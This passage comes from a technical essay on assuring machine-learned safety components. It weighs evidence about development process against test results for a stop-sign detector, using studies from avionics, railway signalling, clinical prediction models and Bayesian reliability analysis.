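The most direct comparison of software levels comes from the C-130J, a military transport aircraft. In a 2003 report quoted by Daniels, Andy German found no significant difference between Level A and Level B software in the rate of anomalies that analysts found by examining the code. This is weak evidence against the standard because most of the code had not yet been through the full verification process, as Daniels, who led one of the teams of analysts, explains in *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019). Even on finished code the comparison would have been a weak test,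 since Level A has only one more objective than Level B and differs mainly in how many checks must be independent.

The same analysis gives some support to using SPARK, a language designed to let tools prove properties of the code. A SPARK program had the fewest anomalies, about four per thousand lines, while the worst program, written in C, had 500 per thousand. Different teams wrote the two programs for different purposes, so the language may explain only part of the gap, and an anomaly is often harmless. The dispute continued in a 2025 mailing-list exchange, *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, in which one engineer says that people in systems safety believe following a process leads to reliable code. Another cites Tokeneer, an access-control program of about 10,000 lines in which people had found only two bugs, and credits tools that establish properties of the code itself,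 which is product evidence.

Railway signalling has enough operating experience to test the link to failure rates. Equipment at the highest safety integrity level, SIL4, should have between one and ten dangerous failures per billion hours. In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, Short added up 710 million equipment hours from public sources and knew of no accident caused by a failure of such equipment. Cautiously assuming one accident, he calculated a rate of 1.4 per billion hours.

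But most dangerous failures do not cause an accident, because there may be no other train nearby or the driver may notice in time. Short estimated the ratio from cases where British trains passed red signals, in which about one in 500 serious cases led to an accident. If signalling failures are similar, one accident implies about 500 dangerous failures, or 700 per billion hours. That is at least 70 times the SIL4 limit and falls in the SIL2 range. Short attributes the high estimate to missing figures for much of the equipment in service. When he used plausible guesses for that equipment, his estimate fell to the edge of the SIL4 range.

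The data are therefore compatible both with the standard working and with it missing its target by a wide margin. Short also had no comparison with equipment built to lower levels, so even a confirmed low rate would not have shown that the extra work at SIL4 caused it.

In his slides, Short compares assurance by process to welding, where nobody can test every weld to destruction, so engineers rely on the procedure and the welder. They first qualify the procedure by making sample welds and breaking them. The experts who ranked software techniques for the original standard had little or no data of this kind and used their judgement. An AMLAS team could collect comparable data by training many detectors with one procedure and testing them all.

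The best measurements come from business software. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, analysed 7,545 defects in a large inventory system that one company developed over about twenty years. Outside assessors rated the company's development process on a five-level maturity scale, from improvised at level 1 to measured and continuously improving at level 5. The table gives the estimated share of defects found during development that were severe, meaning they would crash the system or make an important function fail.

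| Kind of project | Severe share at level 1 | Severe share at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 69% | 44% |
| Highly complex | 66% | 45% |
| Simple | 61% | 60% |
| Clear requirements | 64% | 47% |

On projects with ambiguous requirements, maturity made little difference to defects found before release. Among defects found after release, the share that were severe was lower at higher maturity levels, whether or not the requirements were clear.

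This supports the third premise, and it measures severity, which matters more for safety than a count of all defects. Studying one system in one company also rules out many other explanations, but the company's staff gained experience over the same period and its tools presumably improved, which could also have contributed to the result. Other companies may also see smaller effects on the defects that matter most. Harter and colleagues report that Hewlett-Packard cut the density of defects in its released software by a factor of six over nine years, but cut critical and serious defects by a factor of only 2.5.

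A learnt model does not fit neatly into the table, because its requirements can be partly clear and partly ambiguous. The stop-sign detector has a clear numerical target, but nobody has written down what a stop sign looks like in every kind of weather.

### Clinical prediction models

Medicine offers the closest thing to a direct test on models fitted to data. Researchers have published thousands of clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of some outcome, and other researchers have tested many of them on new patients. Reviewers can use a tool called PROBAST to rate the risk of bias in the study behind a model as high, low or unclear. The rating is largely process evidence, because it is based on questions about how the developers chose patients, measured inputs and outcomes, and analysed the data, including whether they had enough patients and how they handled missing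 values.

Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)*, checked whether the rating predicts how models do on new patients. They first applied the full tool to 102 models and rated 98 at high risk of bias. A short form with six questions identified 96 of these 98 and flagged none of the others. They then applied the short form to 556 models that had been tested on other patients, in 1,147 groups altogether. They rated about 95% of these models at high risk and 20 at low risk.

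The researchers compared each model's AUC on new patients with its AUC in the original study. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so they measured the change as a percentage of the distance above 0.5:

change = (AUC_new − AUC_original) / (AUC_original − 0.5)

| Rating | Median change | Middle half of results | A model with an original AUC of 0.80 would fall to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | −0.9% | −6.2% to +4.2% | 0.797 |
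| High risk of bias | −11.7% | −33.3% to +2.6% | 0.765 |

Models from better-run studies kept more of their original performance. The difference is large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

This is not quite the evidence the third premise needs, because the comparison measures the drop in a model's score. The drop can be small either because the model is good or because its original score was accurate. Suppose two models both have an AUC of 0.76 on new patients, but leakage had raised one model's original score to 0.80. That model shows a drop of 13% and the other shows none, although they are equally good. Some of the gap between the two ratings probably arises this way, and to that extent it shows that a sound process produces trustworthy scores.

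The ratings are also weak evidence about an individual model. A quarter of the results for models rated high-risk were at least 2.6% better on new patients than in the original study. The high-risk label applies to 95% of models, so it cannot help much in choosing among them.

Retel Helmrich, Mikolić and colleagues (2022), in *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?*, examined the same question for models that predict recovery from traumatic brain injury. Models from studies at low risk of bias again kept more of their performance when tested. However, the 245 separate tests covered models from only ten development studies, two of them at low risk. Anything else those two studies had in common, such as unusually good data, could explain the result.

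Reviewers also disagree about the ratings. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* covers 139 reviews that used PROBAST and reports low agreement between raters. PROBAST has specific questions with written guidance, while AMLAS gives reviewers only the word "appropriate", so they would probably agree even less about a model development log.

PROBAST+AI, a 2025 revision of the tool, separates the quality of a model's development (16 questions) from the risk of bias in its evaluation (18 questions), which the original rating combined. For example, a very small test group makes a score unreliable without making the model worse. Repeating the comparison with only the development ratings, and with performance on new patients as the outcome instead of the drop in performance, would come much closer to testing the third premise.

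### Predicting accuracy from facts about training

Machine-learning researchers have tried to predict how well a network will generalise without testing it on new data. They look for a measure, computed from the trained weights or the course of training, that rises and falls with the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on new examples and its error on the training examples. If such a measure were reliable, a developer could write in the log why a detector should do well on new images, and a reviewer could check the reason.

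Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large study, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying common hyperparameters, and tested more than 40 generalization measures. They scored each measure by rank correlation, which compares networks in pairs. A correlation of 0.6 means the measure puts 80% of pairs in the right order, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

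The most promising measures were based on sharpness, which is how quickly the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. Several measures based on the size of the weights predicted the generalisation gap poorly, and some were correlated with it in the wrong direction. This was surprising because theorists had used weight size to prove limits on the gap.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues showed in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that such averages can hide complete failures. A measure might work when developers change the learning rate, fail when they change the depth of the network, and still have a respectable average. They therefore judged each measure by its worst case. Every measure failed completely for at least one kind of change, doing no better than a coin toss.

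*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) also reports evidence against sharpness as a predictor of generalisation, in larger and more modern networks. Sharpness mostly correlated with settings such as the learning rate, and those settings could accompany better or worse generalisation depending on the task. In several cases, sharper models did better on images unlike the training data, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

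The worst case is the relevant one for a safety case, because a reviewer is assessing one model and doesn't know whether it belongs to the group where the measure works. Training decisions did have an effect in these studies, since the networks differed in accuracy because the researchers had changed their hyperparameters. But nobody has found a general rule for inferring that effect from the training record. Even sharpness, the most promising measure, was largely product evidence, because it is a property of the finished weights.

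### Averages and rare failures

All of these studies measure average performance, but safety depends on rare failures. Suppose one sign in 100 appears in fog, and two detectors each miss 2% of signs in clear weather. If the first misses 10% of signs in fog, its overall miss rate is 2.08%. If the second misses 60% of them, its overall miss rate is 2.58%. The second detector is far more dangerous in fog, but their average accuracy is nearly equal.

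So the studies could be wrong about safety in either direction. The clinical ratings might predict average discrimination but not a failure that affects a small group of patients. A training decision might also greatly reduce a rare failure without changing the average, as adding foggy images could do for the detector. Careful decisions could therefore still reduce rare failures even if the record doesn't predict average accuracy.

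But it gives no reason for confidence either. Rare failures are generally harder to predict than average performance. Copies of ResNet-50 trained in the same way had almost equal average accuracy but differed far more on heavily pixelated photographs. Anyone who claims that a sound process prevents rare failures needs evidence about those failures.

Such evidence exists for particular decisions. In both sepsis projects, the researchers identified a failure, changed the training to reduce it and counted how often it still occurred. The failure became much rarer in one project and only slightly rarer in the other.

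### Known errors and good behaviour

Graydon and Holloway distinguish several things people might mean when they say a standard works, and two matter here. A standard might make developers less likely to make particular mistakes, or more likely to catch them. It might also limit the remaining uncertainty about whether a system is safe, which is a much stronger claim.

For learnt models, there is good evidence that avoiding particular mistakes helps. Studies by Kapoor and Narayanan and by Patil and colleagues show that avoiding leakage makes scores more trustworthy and sometimes improves the model. A log showing that a team avoided such mistakes is therefore useful.

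Limiting the remaining uncertainty would require knowing how often models fail when nobody has made a recognised mistake. Imagine 100 projects to build stop-sign detectors, of which 40 produce a detector that fails in fog. Recognised mistakes explain 15 of those failures, and the other 85 projects made none. A reviewer who learns from a truthful log that a team made no such mistake can rule out those 15 projects, which leaves 25 failures among 85. The chance that the team's detector fails in fog drops from 40% to about 29%, which is still far too high for a car, even though the third premise is true in this example.

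The figure of 25 unexplained failures is invented, and nobody has measured the real number. It could be close to zero for a simple task with plentiful data. It is probably larger for a detector on public roads, because a list of recognised mistakes comes from past projects and new conditions can cause new failures. Graydon and Holloway give the example of an old programming rule that banned most backward jumps. The rule may have prevented errors in assembly language, but it does not apply to software in most modern languages.

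Researchers could measure the effect of the whole learning stage, which is stage four of AMLAS. Daniels proposed an experiment for DO-178B in which separate teams would verify the same open-source program to different levels and count the defects they found. For AMLAS, researchers could give many teams the same data and requirements, ask half to follow stage four in full, and test all the detectors on hidden verification data. If 40% of ordinary teams and 20% of AMLAS teams produced a detector that failed, the researchers would need about 80 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That would be expensive with human teams. AI agents could do it for much less, but the result would then apply to models built by agents.

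## What process evidence adds to test results

Suppose a reviewer knows that the stop-sign detector passed its independent verification tests, and then reads a convincing record of how its developers trained it. The record adds evidence of safety only if careful training still makes a safe detector more likely, given the test results. Whether it does depends on how much doubt the tests leave.

### What failure-free tests can show

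A model that fails in a fraction p of cases has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests. The calculation that gave 299 independent recordings for a limit of 1% therefore gives, for any limit p and 95% confidence:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failure-free tests, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one test fails, the 1 in 1,000 limit takes about 4,700 tests.

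The detector's single-frame requirement is easy to test because it allows many failures. If the detector misses 6 signs in 300 independent frames, the team can be more than 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5%. Missing a sign throughout the car's approach is more dangerous. If the detector may do this for no more than one sign in 10,000, the team has to drive past about 30,000 different signs without a complete miss to be 95% confident that it meets the limit.

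These figures also hold only if the tests are a random sample of what the car will meet. AMLAS verification teams deliberately collect hard scenes, which is a good way to find faults but does not directly give a failure rate on the road.

For the most critical systems, testing would take impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers running ten copies continuously would wait about 114,000 years on average for the first failure, or about 114 years with 10,000 copies.

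Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because frequent faults show up early, and later ones take longer to find and improve the system less when fixed. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from a military-style command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Retraining a learnt model can also change every weight, which makes the old model's successful tests weaker evidence about the new one.

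### How many tests process evidence is worth

Suppose the detector is either a bad model that fails once in 100 cases or a good one that fails once in 10,000, and the reviewer initially thinks the two are equally likely. The reviewer then reads the development record and considers such a record nine times as likely to come with a good model as with a bad one. This moves the odds on the good model from 1:1 to 9:1.

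Each failure-free test also moves the odds, but only slightly, because the bad model passes 99% of tests. The odds are multiplied by 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01. The number of tests that would move them as far as the record did is

n = ln 9 / ln(0.9999/0.99) ≈ 221

This puts both kinds of evidence on one scale. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, recommend the same measure, among others, for judging evidence in a safety case. For a claim C and evidence E, it is

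log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

and it comes from codebreaking in the Second World War.

The amount of testing equivalent to a given piece of process evidence changes when failures are rarer. In each row of this table, the bad model fails 100 times as often as the good one.

| Failure rates of the two models | Failure-free tests worth as much as the record | Confidence in the good model after 3,000 failure-free tests alone | Confidence with the record as well |
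|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 | 221 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 | 2,218 | 95.1% | 99.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | 22,193 | 57.4% | 92.4% |

In the top row, the test results are sufficient and the reviewer doesn't need the record. In the bottom row, the record raises the reviewer's confidence from near 50% to fairly high. Process evidence therefore matters most where failures are rare and testing is weakest.

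The figure of 22,193 tests is large mainly because each test reveals so little, so it is less impressive than it looks. The reviewer in the bottom row was 90% confident after reading the record, and 3,000 tests raised this only to 92.4%, leaving most of the original one in ten chance of a bad model. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining evidence of a good development process with a long failure-free test would help but that it "will not be a dramatic improvement".

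A single test failure also outweighs the record, because the bad model is 100 times as likely to fail any given test. One failure turns odds of 9:1 in favour of the good model into about 11:1 against it.

The record is worth less still if most models that pass their tests have a good record anyway. Bloomfield and Rushby show that when a reviewer already has evidence E₁, further evidence E₂ multiplies confidence in the claim by

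P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The numerator of this fraction cannot exceed 1, so if 95% of the models that pass also come with a convincing log, the log can raise confidence by a factor of at most 1/0.95, for example from 80% to 84%. AI agents that can write a fluent log for any model push that share towards 100%.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A real model's failure rate could take any of a wide range of values, so an ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities across all possible rates before testing. Analysts often pick a prior that is convenient to calculate with. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) object in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this adds unjustified assumptions, and that these can dominate the result when the tests contain few or no failures.

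In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only what they can defend. They might say that they have confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target ε. Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the lowest confidence after testing. For failure-free tests, the worst case puts probability θ at exactly ε and the rest just above p, the limit that the engineers want to claim. The two-model example is therefore close to what the method actually does. After n failure-free cases, confidence that the failure rate is at most p is at least

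θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving vehicles. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, and in their example a company aims to be 100 times safer. The table gives the fatality-free miles the company would need to be 95% confident that its vehicles are at least as safe as human drivers. The 50% row follows from the formula but is not in the paper.

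| Starting point | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| Classical statistics, with no prior | 275 million |
| 10% confidence that the company has met its target | 476 million |
| 50% confidence | 273 million |
| 90% confidence | 69 million |

The amount of driving required depends heavily on the company's prior confidence. Moving from even odds to 9:1 reduces it by about 204 million miles, and a company that started with 95% confidence would not have to drive at all. If the company's confidence is below about 50%, this method requires more driving than classical statistics does.

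Zhao and colleagues base the 90% in their paper on simple safety systems that monitor the learnt components and can, for instance, stop the car. They do not base it on a record of careful training. Engineers can build these safety systems without machine learning, verify them by conventional methods, and then check how often similarly verified systems turned out to be free of safety faults. Zhao and colleagues would also accept evidence about the learnt components, such as proofs about a network, where it exists.

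Strong prior confidence in a vehicle's safety can increase the number of test miles needed after an accident. After one death, the company would need 3.9 billion miles to claim a rate of about 4 fatalities per billion miles if it started with 90% prior confidence, compared with 1.15 billion under a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. In the worst case consistent with the company's stated belief, a vehicle that met the target would almost never kill anyone, so one death is strong evidence that the vehicle did not meet it.

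The method also gives the amount of extra driving needed after a change. Suppose the company has driven its 69 million miles in one city and then moves to another, or replaces the software with a new version. If it is certain that the vehicle will be no less safe than before, it needs no more miles. If it is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more, and if it is 80% confident, about 170 million more. So a team that retrains its detector and claims only that the new one is probably no worse loses most of the benefit of its earlier tests.

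### Can a training record justify the prior?

The 9:1 ratio in the example is invented, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of it for machine learning. Conventional software has the same problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the aircraft standard DO-178C, which offers no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development process because the available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed".

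A more modest figure is easier to believe. In the imaginary set of 100 detector projects from the discussion of process and safety, a truthful log free of recognised mistakes lowered the chance of a detector that fails in fog from 40% to 29%, which multiplies the odds on a good detector by only 1.6. If a bad detector fails 1 test in 100 and a good one fails 1 in 10,000, about 47 failure-free tests would raise the odds by the same factor.

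Littlewood and Strigini show what a track record could support. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

Reaching 90%, or 9:1, takes eight successes out of eight. Each success must be a model known to have met its target, and the new project must resemble the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software projects. They ask whether software that lands an aircraft is similar to software that flies it, and one could equally ask whether a truck detector is similar to a car detector.

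A team could instead measure its own procedure, as in the example where 45 of 50 detectors met the fog requirement. A version of the same rule that allows for failures would give the next detector a (45 + 1)/(50 + 2), or 88%, chance of meeting it. This answers the objection well for failures that the tests can detect, but not for rarer ones. If the test set is too small to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, testing 50 detectors on it will not show how often the procedure produces the better kind. Process evidence is therefore hardest to calibrate for rare failures, where it would be most useful. Long records from earlier detectors in use could supply the missing data, if the teams trained them in much the same way.

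Another objection is that a learnt model always has faults, whereas aircraft software may have no critical ones. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers are already 95% confident that the software has no critical faults, n hours of operation without failure can support a prediction of about 10n more. Without that prior confidence, the same n hours would support only an even chance of another n without failure. They leave systems that use machine learning to other papers.

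Conservative Bayesian inference partly answers this objection, since it requires only a low failure rate rather than zero. The engineers could set ε at one completely missed sign in 100,000, but they would still need a reason to believe that the detector has reached that rate. They can read every line of a short conventional program and reasonably conclude that it may be perfect. Inspecting a network in a similar way would not show that it misses one sign in 100,000 rather than one in 1,000. The objection remains strong for image detectors. It is weaker for a property that the model's structure guarantees, such as monotonicity in a monotone network, or for a simple monitor that can overrule the model.

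The most serious objection is that developers and testers may misunderstand the operating environment in the same way. In Britain, people who help children cross the road near schools hold up a round stop sign on a pole. Suppose the requirements describe only fixed, octagonal signs. The developers would train on those signs and keep an excellent log, and the verification team would collect difficult photographs of the same signs. The detector could then pass every test and still miss the round sign held by a person in the road. If there is a 2% chance of an omission that serious, neither the log nor the tests can raise confidence above 98%.

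Using separate teams helps less than expected. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, different teams wrote versions of the same program. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. For the detector, a better remedy is to have someone with different knowledge, such as a road-safety officer, review the requirements, and then to study near misses once the car is in use. Both can reveal an omission of this kind, which a fuller account of the learning rate cannot do.

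### Grounds for trusting the tests

Process evidence can also help show that the test results are valid. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the verification test is so flawed that even a bad detector would pass it, for example because the network borrowed from the truck had already been trained on the verification images. If a bad detector fails 1 time in 100, a good one fails 1 time in 10,000, and the two are equally likely before testing, then 3,000 failure-free tests give only 94% confidence that the detector is good. Without the possible flaw, they would give more than 99.99%. More tests of the same kind would hardly raise the 94%, because a bad detector would pass those too if the test were flawed.

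If the team's records reduce the chance of such a flaw from 5% to 1%, the same 3,000 tests give almost 99% confidence. In this case, the most useful part of the log is the list of recordings used to train the truck network. A reviewer can check whether that list overlaps with the verification data, which is much easier than finding out whether careful teams produce nine good detectors for every bad one.

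Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, work through a similar case for conventional software. Their tests depend on an oracle, which decides whether an output is correct. For a detector, the oracle is the labels on the test images. An oracle based on a vague specification may accept wrong outputs. In their example, an incorrect system passes its tests 33% of the time. This falls to 13% when they require, before testing begins, good evidence that the specification is testable.

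Bloomfield and Rushby stress that the probabilities are invented, but the calculation shows how the extra evidence made the same test result more informative. A pass was about three times as likely from a correct system as from an incorrect one before the extra evidence, and about seven and a half times as likely after it.

Other entries in an AMLAS log can do the same, such as the number of candidates tested or dates showing whether developers saw any verification results before training the final model. These entries suit a confidence argument attached at an assurance claim point.

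### Putting numbers on confidence

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases, gives such calculations a secondary role. Reviewers first check that the narrow claims imply the broad ones, then look for defeaters, and only then estimate the probability that each claim is true. In the 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what engineers measured from what the measurement means. For example, a log might show that the loss was flat for ten passes, but someone still has to justify the step from that to the claim that the detector will work in fog.

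The 2025 report replaces the two simple rules Bloomfield and Rushby had used to combine claims, because these almost always gave very low confidence at the top of a large argument. The new rules depend on how the claims are related. If two items of evidence address the same claim independently, the remaining doubt is the product of the doubts each would leave on its own. Suppose a reviewer would be 95% confident in the detector from its tests alone and 60% confident from its training record alone. The remaining doubt is 5% × 40%, or 2%, so confidence is 98%. If the record addresses only doubts that the tests have already removed, confidence stays at 95%.

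That choice of rule can matter more than the estimates it combines. Bloomfield and Rushby combine three claims, held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence, under different assumptions and get results from 55% to 99.7%. Training records and test results often come from the same company and the same requirements, so a reviewer should hesitate to treat them as independent.

Averaging has a different weakness, which Graydon and Holloway found in several earlier methods. Suppose a reviewer has 50% confidence in the internal test results (G4.2) and 95% in the development approach (G4.3). The average is 72.5%. If the team replaces G4.3 with its three supporting claims, each also at 95%, the average rises to about 84% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of example contrived. They reply that averaging suits only arguments that divide naturally into separate parts, and that if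 someone divided a part further, confidence in the smaller claims would change to match.

Other recent methods use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives each step of reasoning its own opinion, so a reviewer can record doubt about an inference even when the evidence is solid. It uses different rules for independent and dependent evidence. An AMLAS team could use this method to state how far a good process supports a good model, but the team would have to supply the number.

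Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, show where such numbers come from in practice. Their detector finds traffic cones at roadworks. It found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives

belief = 2334 / (2334 + 106 + 2) ≈ 0.956

and an uncertainty of only 0.0008. They then add uncertainty to allow for doubts about the quality of the data set. This is the more defensible use of process evidence, since it adjusts how far to trust a test. The belief of 0.956 still needs careful reading. It is essentially the share of cones detected, and if the requirement were 97%, these same counts would be strong evidence that the detector fails it.

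The formula also includes a prior opinion, called the base rate, which a team could set from its training record. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase the expected value for the cone detector by only 0.0003, because the test had 2,440 observations. With ten observations, the same change would add almost 0.07.

None of these methods appears to assign a weight to claims about training. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates confidence in learnt components for particular situations, and its examples of evidence are tests, field data and near misses. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) includes people and methods among the headings for organising a safety case, so process evidence has a clear place there. However, it lists measuring confidence as a remaining weakness of Assurance 2.0.

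Effort is another obstacle. Diemert and Weber (2026) note in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* that earlier work found the extra effort to be a barrier to using such methods, and they compare how the number of judgements grows with the size of the argument. A small team can avoid most of this work by trying a few weights for its training record. With 3,000 failure-free tests and possible failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, a record that adds nothing leaves confidence at 95.1%, one that multiplies the odds by 1.6 gives 96.9%, and one that multiplies them by nine gives 99.4%. If the team would release the detector only at 99.4%, its decision depends on the ninefold weight, which nobody has measured, and it should run more tests.
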